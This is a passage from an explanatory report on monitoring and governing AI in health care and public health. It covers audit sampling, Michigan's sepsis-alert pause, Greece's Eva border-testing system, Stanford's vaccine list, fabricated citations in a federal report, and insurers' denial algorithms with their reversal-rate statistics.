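| 50 | 3 | 8% | 58% | 1.7 weeks |
| 50 | 4 | 2% | 35% | 2.8 weeks |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 72% | 1.4 weeks |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 92% | 1.1 weeks |

If the sample stays at 50, the hospital can reduce false alarms only by taking longer to discover a real problem. A larger sample improves both, but someone has to read the extra summaries. A hospital that can't check 200 a week could combine four weekly samples of 50 and investigate if it finds eight or more errors. Over four weeks, this would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, compared with 28% for the weekly three-error rule. It would still catch a 6% error rate 92% of the time, but that might take a month. A cautious hospital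 could use both rules, with the weekly one prompting a quick look and the monthly one a full investigation.

These figures assume that the auditors find every error. If they find only 60%, a true error rate of 6% looks like 3.6%, and the weekly rule triggers in 27% of weeks instead of 58%. Auditors therefore need more time per summary than the doctor who signed it, and they should look at the chart before the draft.

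A random sample is also poor at detecting harm to a small group. Suppose one patient in ten needs an interpreter, and the software makes errors in 20% of their summaries and 2% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 3.8%, so the weekly rule triggers in only about 30% of weeks. Even then, the three errors that trigger it may not look like a pattern. The usual sample includes only about five of these patients. Checking an extra 25 of their summaries each week would find five more errors on average, making the problem hard to miss.

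For many systems, the outcomes needed to check their outputs become known late or never. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but it may take years to find out that a model's predictions of cancer risk were wrong. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists among the unsolved problems how to audit systems when outcomes are late or sparse and how to choose which measurements should trigger action.

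### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Override rates are easy to collect because the software records them automatically. Suppose reviewers override 78 of every 1,000 drafts in January and 43 in June. The table shows two possible explanations for the drop, using invented figures.

| Per 1,000 drafts | January | June, if the software improved | June, if reviewers became less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
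| Drafts with an error | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers overrode | 60 | 24 | 25 |
| Correct drafts that they overrode | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 78 | 43 | 43 |
| Errors that got through | 40 | 16 | 75 |

The override rate is the same in both June columns, but almost five times as many errors get through in the second. The hospital has to check drafts that reviewers accepted to tell the two cases apart. In a sample of 50 accepted drafts, it would find about one error if the software had improved and about four if the reviewers had stopped looking. Planted test cases would also distinguish the two, since they measure the reviewers directly.

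A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may have got worse or a new doctor may prefer different wording. Recording the reason for each override at the time helps to explain the rise, provided that someone reads those reasons.

### Michigan's pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, including Michigan's. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

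The study did not measure the software's accuracy, which may not have fallen. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and many of the alerts may have been correct. But a correct alert is of little use to a nurse who has no time to act on it, and hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis rather than a new virus.

A big advantage of using the number of alerts as a warning sign is that hospitals don't need to know who really had sepsis. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts was 9% in the week of the first Covid-19 case, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% over the next three weeks. A rule to investigate when the share reached one and a half times its usual level would have triggered in the third week, before Michigan's pause. Hospitals can monitor the incoming data in the same way, for instance by counting patients with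 no recent laboratory result.

Michigan's pause also shows the value of incident reports, because the nurses noticed a problem that no dashboard had flagged in time. But reports can't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors went unreported, and a drop in reports may mean that staff have given up on reporting. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that complaints and later audits alone are not enough, and combines clinicians' feedback with technical monitoring and structured scoring of outputs. It contrasts this approach with a study of note-drafting software across 8,527 visits, which measured documentation time and burnout but not the notes' accuracy.

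Reporting a problem has to be quick. A nurse can do it in a few seconds with a button beside the draft that automatically attaches the draft and the system version. If staff have to fill in a separate form on another website, they will mostly report disasters.

### Suspension, fallback and restart

A hospital should write its stopping rule before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. For the discharge software, the hospital could investigate after three errors in a week, and stop the drafting after two such weeks in a row or after a single error that might have killed someone. Any given pair of consecutive weeks would have only a 0.6% chance of meeting the two-week condition if the error rate were 2%, and a 34% chance if it were 6%.

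The owner can switch off only part of the software. If the errors are all in the medicine lists, the software can keep drafting the rest of each summary while doctors write the lists by hand. With 60 discharges a day and five minutes for each list, this takes five hours of doctors' time daily, and the hospital has to know in advance where those hours will come from. For summaries that have already gone out, the hospital can use the provenance records to identify every patient whose summary came from the faulty version. Someone must then check those patients' doses and telephone their family doctors.

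The fallback for a sepsis model might be the simple scoring rules that hospitals used before, or a nurse who screens patients at set times. Some hospitals may find it hard to return to these methods. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on alerts should practise working without them, since its staff may have lost the habit of screening for themselves.

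The hospital should set separate conditions for restarting the software. It should know what caused the errors, run the repaired software on the cases that went wrong, and then check new drafts before anyone relies on them. If 150 consecutive drafts contain no dose errors, the hospital can rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence. This takes three weeks at 50 checks a week, so the hospital would have to check more drafts each day to finish sooner.

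The same caution applies to any update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* treats each one as a change that needs criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the old version. Returning to it may be impossible if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and has already retired that version, so the purchase contract has to cover this.

### How many hospitals do this

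The published evidence of monitoring is thin. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The studies may have left out arrangements that the hospitals had, and 12 studies can't represent all hospitals, so Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is too strong. But other hospitals can't learn how to oversee these systems from studies that don't describe it.

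Survey results are more encouraging, though they rely on hospitals' own accounts. Nong and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, though one such test falls far short of weekly monitoring.

Hospitals can't leave the testing of AI devices to regulators. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

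In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance. It asks hospitals to set up AI governance, test systems locally, monitor their quality and report safety events confidentially. The guidance was voluntary when it appeared, and the two organisations planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification to follow. (Legal duties to monitor are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

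ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, may provide a national view of how AI devices perform in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is seeking American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating these devices after deployment. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide who may switch them off and how staff would notice a failure.

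## AI in public health decisions about whole populations

When a health agency tests one traveller in six or ranks thousands of staff for a vaccine, every decision can follow the rules while the overall pattern is wrong. An auditor can check a doubtful discharge summary against the patient's chart, but often no single case would reveal a faulty pattern. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that the fault may lie in what a system does in aggregate, whereas people can usually appeal only against a single decision.

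In *Global public health intelligence*, an account of WHO's practices, Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023) note that policymakers find outbreak detection difficult to evaluate because nobody can readily count the cases and deaths it averted. Several bodies usually share a public health decision, as in the invented travel warning described earlier. Officials also owe the public their reasons, because people can't opt out of a border policy the way a patient can refuse a drug.

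AI enters public health decisions when software searches for signs of an outbreak or allocates scarce resources, and when officials use it to write up evidence.

### What outbreak surveillance leaves out

The German screening described earlier uses Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led platform. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO's *Collaboration* explains that EIOS processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of online sources and tags them by topic, using keyword rules in several languages. Each agency then chooses which sources and topics its analysts see.

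*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much people narrow down what a surveillance dashboard collects. Between June and October 2023, the Korean disease control agency's EIOS dashboard collected 99,945 items. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 that met the agency's criteria, such as an unusual cluster of deaths. After checking these against other sources, they kept 425 as possible threats to the country. The agency shared 35 of the 425 internally and published information on 96.

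WHO's analysts compare a suspicious report with other reports and past trends and consult disease experts. They can then discard it, watch it for a week or two, or ask for verification. In an example from Hamblion and colleagues, software shows an analyst an article about unexpected deaths with vomiting and diarrhoea in a province where cholera is rare. The software has no further role. WHO's cholera experts agree that the report is worth pursuing, and the next day WHO's office in the country confirms the outbreak with the health ministry.

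EIOS misses some outbreaks entirely. Kim and colleagues suggest that the low number of events from parts of Africa and East Asia may reflect weak local surveillance or gaps in the languages EIOS covers. WHO is working on transcribing radio broadcasts to cover places where little news appears online. Sources can also stop working without anyone noticing. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues checked the 56 sources that the Robert Koch Institute had chosen, 21 were supplying no articles, and EIOS had marked only five of those as inactive. An analyst who sees no articles from a region can't tell whether the source has failed or there was nothing to report, but a weekly count of articles per source would reveal most such failures.

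Nobody knows how many threats these filters miss. The institute's 56 sources included 15 of the 20 signals its team reported over two weeks, and the wider selection described earlier included 16. The other four came from restricted official channels. But the count covers only signals the team found, so it leaves out any threat that everyone missed. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, a 2013 study, applied a stricter test by checking six separate detection systems against bird flu events in March 2010. Each system found between 31% and 38% of the events, and a combination of systems found 72%. The systems have changed since then, but the result suggests an agency may gain more from adding a second, different system than from adding sources to the one it has.

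Korea's agency recorded eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. This probably overstates the national system's speed, because WHO verifies and assesses events before posting them and may have spotted some of the eight just as early. Korea first learned of seven other events from WHO's postings.

Newer AI functions will affect what analysts read. WHO's *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype* (2025) gives 13 October 2025 as the scheduled launch date for the second version of EIOS. Planned additions include summaries of groups of articles and a relevance score developed with the Robert Koch Institute. The score learns from examples labelled by analysts and ranks "noise" lower. This could save a lot of reading, but a score that learns from past choices will probably work less well on a new disease than on familiar ones.

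Reading a random sample of the low-ranked articles is a weak check. If one in 500 of them mattered, an analyst who read 50 a week would find one about every ten weeks. A better test is to score archived articles from the weeks before known outbreaks and see how high the first reports rank. People also have to keep changing the criteria. *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how a team of epidemiologists set extra screening criteria for Covid-19 and continually reassessed them.

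### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about 17% of arriving households. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva selected whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system. Eva used reinforcement learning, which means it adjusted its selections based on the results of earlier ones.

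Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped travellers into types, in practice by country and region, and estimated the share infected in each type from recent tests. Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so raw rates from small groups were misleading. Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each group's estimate towards the general average and pulls harder when the group has few tests. In a simplified version with invented figures, it adds 1,000 imaginary tests with two positives to every group:

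estimated share infected = (positives + 2) / (tests + 1,000)

A small country with one positive in 20 tests has a raw rate of 5% but an estimated rate of 0.29% (3/1,020). A country with ten positives in 2,000 tests has a raw rate of only 0.5% but a higher estimated rate of 0.40% (12/3,000). The second country gets priority because the evidence against it is stronger.

Eva sent most tests to the types with the highest estimates and some to types on which it had little data. It used no results more than 16 days old, so without these exploratory tests it would soon have had no recent data on places with moderate rates and could have missed a sudden rise there.

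Bastani and colleagues reweighted Eva's results to estimate what other testing policies would have found. For example, if Eva tested half the arrivals from a region and found ten infections, about 20 infected people had arrived, and randomly testing 17% of arrivals would have caught three or four of them.

| Alternative policy | Infections found, as a share of Eva's, August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
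| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Testing by cases per head in the country of origin | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Testing by deaths per head | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Testing by share of positive tests | 79.7% | 87.1% |

In the peak season Eva therefore found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. The October differences from the last three policies are close to the margin of error. Models that used public statistics to pick out high-risk countries did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, although this comparison treated Eva's own estimates as the correct answers. One reason may be that changes in reported cases typically trailed those among travellers by nine days.

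The people who built and ran Eva also evaluated it, and several were members of the government's Covid-19 taskforce. They measured infections found at the border, not illness prevented. Greece returned to lockdown when the tourist season ended, and the study can't show how much worse the autumn would have been without Eva. The study is still much stronger evidence than most public agencies have for their algorithms.

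Officials kept control of the rules and the larger decisions. They set the number of tests for each port, and an expert committee approved testing samples in groups of five but rejected larger groups. Within those limits, the choice of whom to test was entirely algorithmic, so it was a delegated action. Eva only advised on which countries to add to the "grey list", whose travellers had to show a negative test before arrival. An estimated infection rate above 0.5% typically started a discussion with the taskforce, and the Prime Minister's office reviewed and authorised the result. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer.

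The division suited the stakes, because an unnecessary test meant a swab and a day or two of isolation for a traveller, and the next results corrected Eva's estimates. Grey-listing a country reduced non-essential travel from it by about 39% and could cause diplomatic trouble. Bastani and colleagues considered a fixed cut-off, but officials found it hard to say how many infections a given loss of tourism was worth, and they wanted to be able to weigh other considerations. That wish is reasonable, but unless officials publish those considerations, outsiders cannot tell whether a country stayed off the list because its hospitals were coping or because its tourists spent a lot.

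### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford Medicine used a much simpler algorithm in December 2020 to decide which staff would get its first Covid-19 vaccines. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that higher-ranking doctors who faced less risk from patients came ahead of residents, the doctors in training who were putting breathing tubes into Covid-19 patients. Stanford had about 1,300 residents, and only seven of them were included in the first 5,000 vaccines.

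The formula awarded points using rules written by people and involved no machine learning. Government Technology reports that staff earned points based on age (65 and over, or 25 and under), state health guidelines and features of their job, including how common Covid-19 was in their job group and department. According to an email that Michigan Public (2020) describes, residents ranked low because they had no assigned location and most were young.

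Filling in the missing location might not have been enough. Suppose a formula gives up to three points for age and up to three for Covid-19 in a person's unit. A 68-year-old doctor from a busy ward, who now sees patients only by video, gets three for age and two for the ward. A 29-year-old resident in intensive care gets none for age and, because the location field is empty, none for the unit. Filling in the field would give the resident three points, still fewer than the older doctor's five. The formula would also have to account for who was meeting infected patients in person.

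It would also need a clear aim. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, point out that aiming to prevent deaths can produce a different list from aiming to prevent infections. Suppose the older doctor has a 1% chance of infection that winter and a 2% chance of dying if infected, while the resident has a 20% chance of infection and a 0.02% chance of dying if infected. The older doctor is five times as likely to die, even without meeting any patients, but the resident is 20 times as likely to be infected. A hospital could defend either aim, or one that also counts the patients a resident might infect, but it can't leave the choice to whoever sets the points.

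Stanford's administrators at first blamed the algorithm. Ross and Brodwin rightly reject this, because the software did what its designers had programmed it to do. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Government Technology that the mistake was to ask an algorithm the wrong question. He had found a similar mistake in software that selected patients for extra care. He and his colleagues estimated that correcting it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

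Simple rules are easier to explain than Eva's statistics, but they did not prevent Stanford's mistake, perhaps because its staff assumed that rules they understood would produce the list they intended. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have emailed the tool to staff and asked them to enter their details. Even counting the listed staff by job would have exposed the problem in minutes. The reporter Karen Hao, whom Marketplace interviewed, had found that many other hospitals used only the staff member's department. That rule is easier to check, but it could also fail residents who rotate between departments.

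The residents protested, and Stanford quickly changed its plan so that they had priority and set up a committee to represent all its staff. The residents could organise within a day because they worked in the same buildings and could see who was on the list, whereas people whom a national formula passes over may never find out.

### A health report that cited studies nobody wrote

AI can also affect a population through a document. In May 2025 a commission chaired by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies the commission cited did not appear to exist. The commission credited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, with a paper on adolescents' mental health that she had not written.

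The Washington Post then found that some of the web links in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its citations. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. The markers are strong evidence that someone used such software for at least some of the references, but they do not show who used it or whether it also shaped the conclusions. A provenance record might have answered both questions.

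The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described the problem as "formatting issues", although the report had cited research that does not exist. She referred a question about AI to the health department, which replaced the false citations and maintained that the report's substance had not changed. Some of the conclusions may well have had other support, but readers of the first version could not tell which ones.

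A basic source check would have caught all seven. At two minutes per footnote, one person could check in about 17 hours whether each of the 522 sources existed, and software could do most of the work faster. Checking a random sample of 50 footnotes would have been much less reliable, with only about a 51% chance of including any of the seven.

Checking that a cited study exists does not show whether the report describes it correctly. Mariana Figueiro, whose sleep research the report cited, told NOTUS that her study had tested college students, not children. To catch such errors, someone has to compare each paper with the sentence that cites it. At ten minutes per citation, checking the whole report would take about 87 hours, or two to three days for a team of five, which is little time for a document meant to guide national policy on children's health.

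### Health agencies' rules for their own AI

The US health department made ChatGPT available to all its staff in September 2025. Its message to them advised treating the answers as suggestions and considering original sources before any significant decision. The department followed this in December 2025 with an AI strategy that covers governance, shared infrastructure, staff training, research and the delivery of care. It also publishes an inventory of its AI uses, with 271 active or planned for 2024. (Government-wide rules add safeguards for uses with a high impact, which the section on legal duties covers.)

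The inventory includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. One of the CDC's tools, TowerScout, searches aerial photographs for cooling towers, which can spread Legionnaires' disease, so that investigators know where to look. People can easily check its output because a tower is either there or not.

Under Britain's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, government bodies should keep meaningful human control at the right stages. A separate transparency standard requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. WHO issued ethical principles for AI in health in 2021 and guidance on large generative models in 2024, but addressed them mainly to governments, developers and health-care providers. Both documents give less guidance on how WHO's own analysts should use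 AI.

These policies suit named systems better than everyday writing. The public can learn from an inventory that staff use a chatbot to draft documents, but not whether anyone checked the references in a particular report. Following the department's advice to consult original sources would have prevented the false citations. An agency could turn this advice into a requirement by having a named person confirm, before publication, that they have opened every source.

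### When an approved system still lacks public authority

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, argue that an agency can follow all its own rules and still lack public authorisation. Regulators, professional bodies and committees can establish that a system is safe, lawful and useful. For public authorisation, the institution must also be able to justify its use of power to the people subject to it, including those who disagree, and they must be able to influence and challenge it.

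Their central concept is the "unclaimed decision", a consequential choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public. Stanford's choice between preventing deaths and preventing infections seems to be one. A regulator who checks that software classifies referrals accurately has not decided what should count as urgent, and neither has the doctor who works through the resulting queue. Individual consent can't substitute for someone taking that responsibility, because a patient may decline an AI tool in the consulting room and still wait in a queue that AI has sorted.

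Liu and Liu propose three minimum conditions for consequential uses:

- People can find out that the system is in use.
- Those affected have a structured say before the institution fixes its purpose and rules.
- Someone outside the team that runs the system can trigger a formal review under conditions set in advance.

Liu and Liu add five questions: what the system is for, who gains and who bears the burdens, whom it excludes, what choice and means of challenge people have, and whether its use remains justified over time. A good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. For high-impact uses that people can't avoid, they would give representatives of those affected formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the system.

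People often do not know that AI is involved in their care. *Trustworthy AI in Health*, a 2026 policy brief by Colbert, Druga and colleagues, reports that women in a German mammography programme did not learn that AI was involved in their screening, although the software had regulatory certification. In an American survey that Liu and Liu cite, 62.7% of adults strongly agreed that it was important to be told about AI in their care.

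Missing public scrutiny can also leave practical risks unexamined. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) cites the 2023 collapse of Babylon Health, a British company whose services included an AI symptom checker. The collapse disrupted care for about 2.8 million people in Rwanda. The essay argues that public bodies should scrutinise purchases of health AI as they would any other major public decision. A public hearing before the contract might not have saved the company, but someone would probably have asked who would care for its patients if it failed.

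Liu and Liu acknowledge that their framework is untested and could delay useful systems, tire participants and favour large organisations. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who also wants democratic control of AI, accepts that such decision-making is costly and that it is hard to establish exactly who is affected. The public also may not want what campaigners expect. Two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members, preferred accuracy to explainability in the health-care cases they considered.

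### How much discretion experts need in an emergency

Eva is a hard case for this argument. Its designers consulted lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers, and met the government's Covid-19 committee twice a week. If travellers and the residents of tourist islands had no formal say, Eva failed the second condition. But it found many more infections than the random testing that Greece had first planned, and months of consultation could have lasted the whole tourist season.

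Experts also need room to change their minds. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, note that in the summer of 2020 scientists still disagreed about whether contaminated surfaces spread the virus and how reliable rapid tests were. A rule the public approved in May might have been wrong by August. Some of the relevant information is also confidential, because governments share early reports with WHO on that condition. These are good reasons to let a small group act on an uncertain estimate.

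They are weaker reasons for keeping the decision closed to scrutiny afterwards. Greek officials could have published their grounds for each grey-listing within days, leaving out anything confidential. Some emergencies also allow more time than others. Hospitals knew for weeks that vaccines were coming, so Stanford could have asked its residents about the formula before using it.

Before an emergency, the public could decide, through a parliament or citizens' panel, what data a border system may collect, whether it may treat people differently by age or nationality, and who can stop it. Eva's designers made some of these choices themselves. They left occupation off the form because asking for it seemed too invasive, though it might have helped predict infection. During an outbreak, experts would set thresholds, and each emergency measure would expire after a fixed period. A grey-listing could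 lapse after two weeks, for example, unless the Prime Minister's office renewed it and published the estimated infection rate and its other reasons.

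## Appeals and required human decisions in health insurance

Unlike the travellers whom Greece's software picked for a test, who could do little about it, American patients whose insurer refuses to pay for care have two protections, at least on paper. A law or contract often requires a person to make the decision to refuse, and the patient can appeal. Insurers handle so many requests that both protections have been tried on a large scale, though much of the evidence comes from lawsuits that are still undecided.

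### From request to appeal

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the patient or doctor gets its approval first. Insurers use it to save money and discourage care of little value. It is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Americans choose over traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in these plans in 2024. In 2026, 95% of members belong to a plan that requires approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023.

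In an invented example, a woman of 82 with a mended hip is ready to leave hospital, and the hospital asks her insurer to pay for a nursing facility. Software compares the request with coverage rules or with the records of earlier patients, and either approves it or passes it to a reviewer. If the reviewer is not satisfied, a medical director, who is a doctor working for the insurer, signs a refusal. The woman receives a letter with the reason and instructions for appealing. If she appeals, the insurer reviews the request again, often with more records from the hospital. Meanwhile, she stays in a hospital bed, goes home without the facility's therapy, or pays for the facility herself.

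A human decision is usually required only for refusals. This is sensible because a wrong refusal can harm a patient, while a wrong approval wastes money. But the medical director sees only requests that the software did not approve, so each one already seems suspect, which encourages automation bias.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, a large insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to review bills for care that patients have already had. Prior authorisation happens before care, but doctors sign off on the software's output in much the same way. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a California lawsuit state their case, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services and picks out claims that lack the diagnosis codes its policy requires. Cigna says a medical director looks at the procedure, the code,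 the policy and other basic information on the claim, and can then approve the denial. The patients who are suing say that doctors signed denials in batches without evaluating any patient's claim.

The dispute began when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one doctor's work, if each claim had taken five minutes. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not prove the patients' case even if it were correct. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

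The dispute is partly about what the doctor was supposed to decide. A doctor may need little more than a second to see that a code is not on a list, but if that was the whole task, the signature added almost nothing to the software's work. The doctor had neither the time nor the information to decide whether the patient needed the test. Even five minutes with the same screen might not have helped much, because the reason for the test may be in notes that nobody sent with the bill.

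In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim, for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, the judge found nothing in the patients' plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Two other claims went ahead. One is that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests. The other rests on a California statute that, the patients argue, requires licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary.

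The judge dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs from both legal claims, accepting Cigna's argument that they lacked standing to blame PxDx for their denials. Cigna supported the argument with an affidavit from one of its doctors. The insurer has the record of how it processed each insurance claim, but a patient may have to sue to find out. Patients would find out much sooner if they could request a provenance record.

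By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in their position, and a deadline in January 2027 for Cigna's opposition. The schedule in force at the time set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

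### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, promised members in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth instead used nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, so the allegation rests on a "faulty premise". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later the question of whether the software made those decisions. Federal Medicare law had already overridden several of the families' state-law claims, so the remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its contract.

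The order requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how its internal AI review board oversaw the software, and of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. The staff records may matter most. If a coordinator's appraisal depended on keeping stays close to the predicted length, the software was acting as a manager in the sense described at the start, regardless of who signed the refusal. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the software's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines, so the case may show how staff used the predictions but not whether the predictions were any good.

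The judge cites a Senate investigation of October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. Because it adopted both at once, the rise can't be attributed to the software alone. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives later figures, in which naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth has told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of care, so a contractor can evidently refuse most requests without this software.

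The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. The two sides are also arguing about damages. One measure, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), is how much members overpaid for insurance that did not deliver the promised human decision. This measure would also compensate members who never had a claim refused.

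### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Critics of these systems often cite how many denials insurers reverse on appeal. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, notes that lawsuits allege reversal rates of 90% for some widely used coverage algorithms. The best official figures are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). They cover requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers account for about 86% of Medicare Advantage membership, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

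The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for refusals that naviHealth had issued and, according to Becker's, 99.7% across all of UnitedHealth's appealed refusals.

It doesn't follow that 95% of refusals were wrong. Out of 10,000 requests, these rates give 1,200 refusals, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. The other 984 refusals went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many of them were mistakes. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, then

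error rate among all refusals = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

The inspector general's figures supply *a* and *r* but not *u*, and the answer depends mostly on *u*.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals out of 1,200 | Error rate among all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% |
| 10% | 304 | 25% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% |

The value could be low, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would leave weaker cases among the 984. But it could also be high, because an appeal takes energy and help. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that some of the material patients must read is written for people with a year of college, and that rural practices often lack staff to appeal on a patient's behalf. If people give up because they are ill, confused or alone, the unappealed refusals may be wrong nearly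 as often as the appealed ones.

The true figure could be below even 17%, because the formula counts every reversal as a mistake. Sometimes the hospital sends a missing document with the appeal, and the first reviewer may have been right on the evidence available. Cigna similarly says that its medical directors reverse PxDx denials when someone supplies information that establishes medical need. The inspector general concluded only that the high reversal rate indicates that some patients were at first refused necessary care, and that it raises concerns about the refusals nobody appealed.

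A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials of long-term care hospital stays. The original denials may have been sounder, or the people who heard the appeals may have reapplied the same strict criteria.

A regulator could estimate *u* directly by having independent doctors review the full charts for a random sample of unappealed refusals. If the doctors judged 60 out of 200 refusals to be wrong, *u* would probably lie between 24% and 37%, and the error rate among all refusals between 37% and 47%. That is precise enough to act on, and reviewing 200 charts would cost little compared with making 53 million decisions a year. The inspector general has recommended a less direct approach, in which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid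 Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, would collect data on every request and address problems in first reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on nursing facilities.

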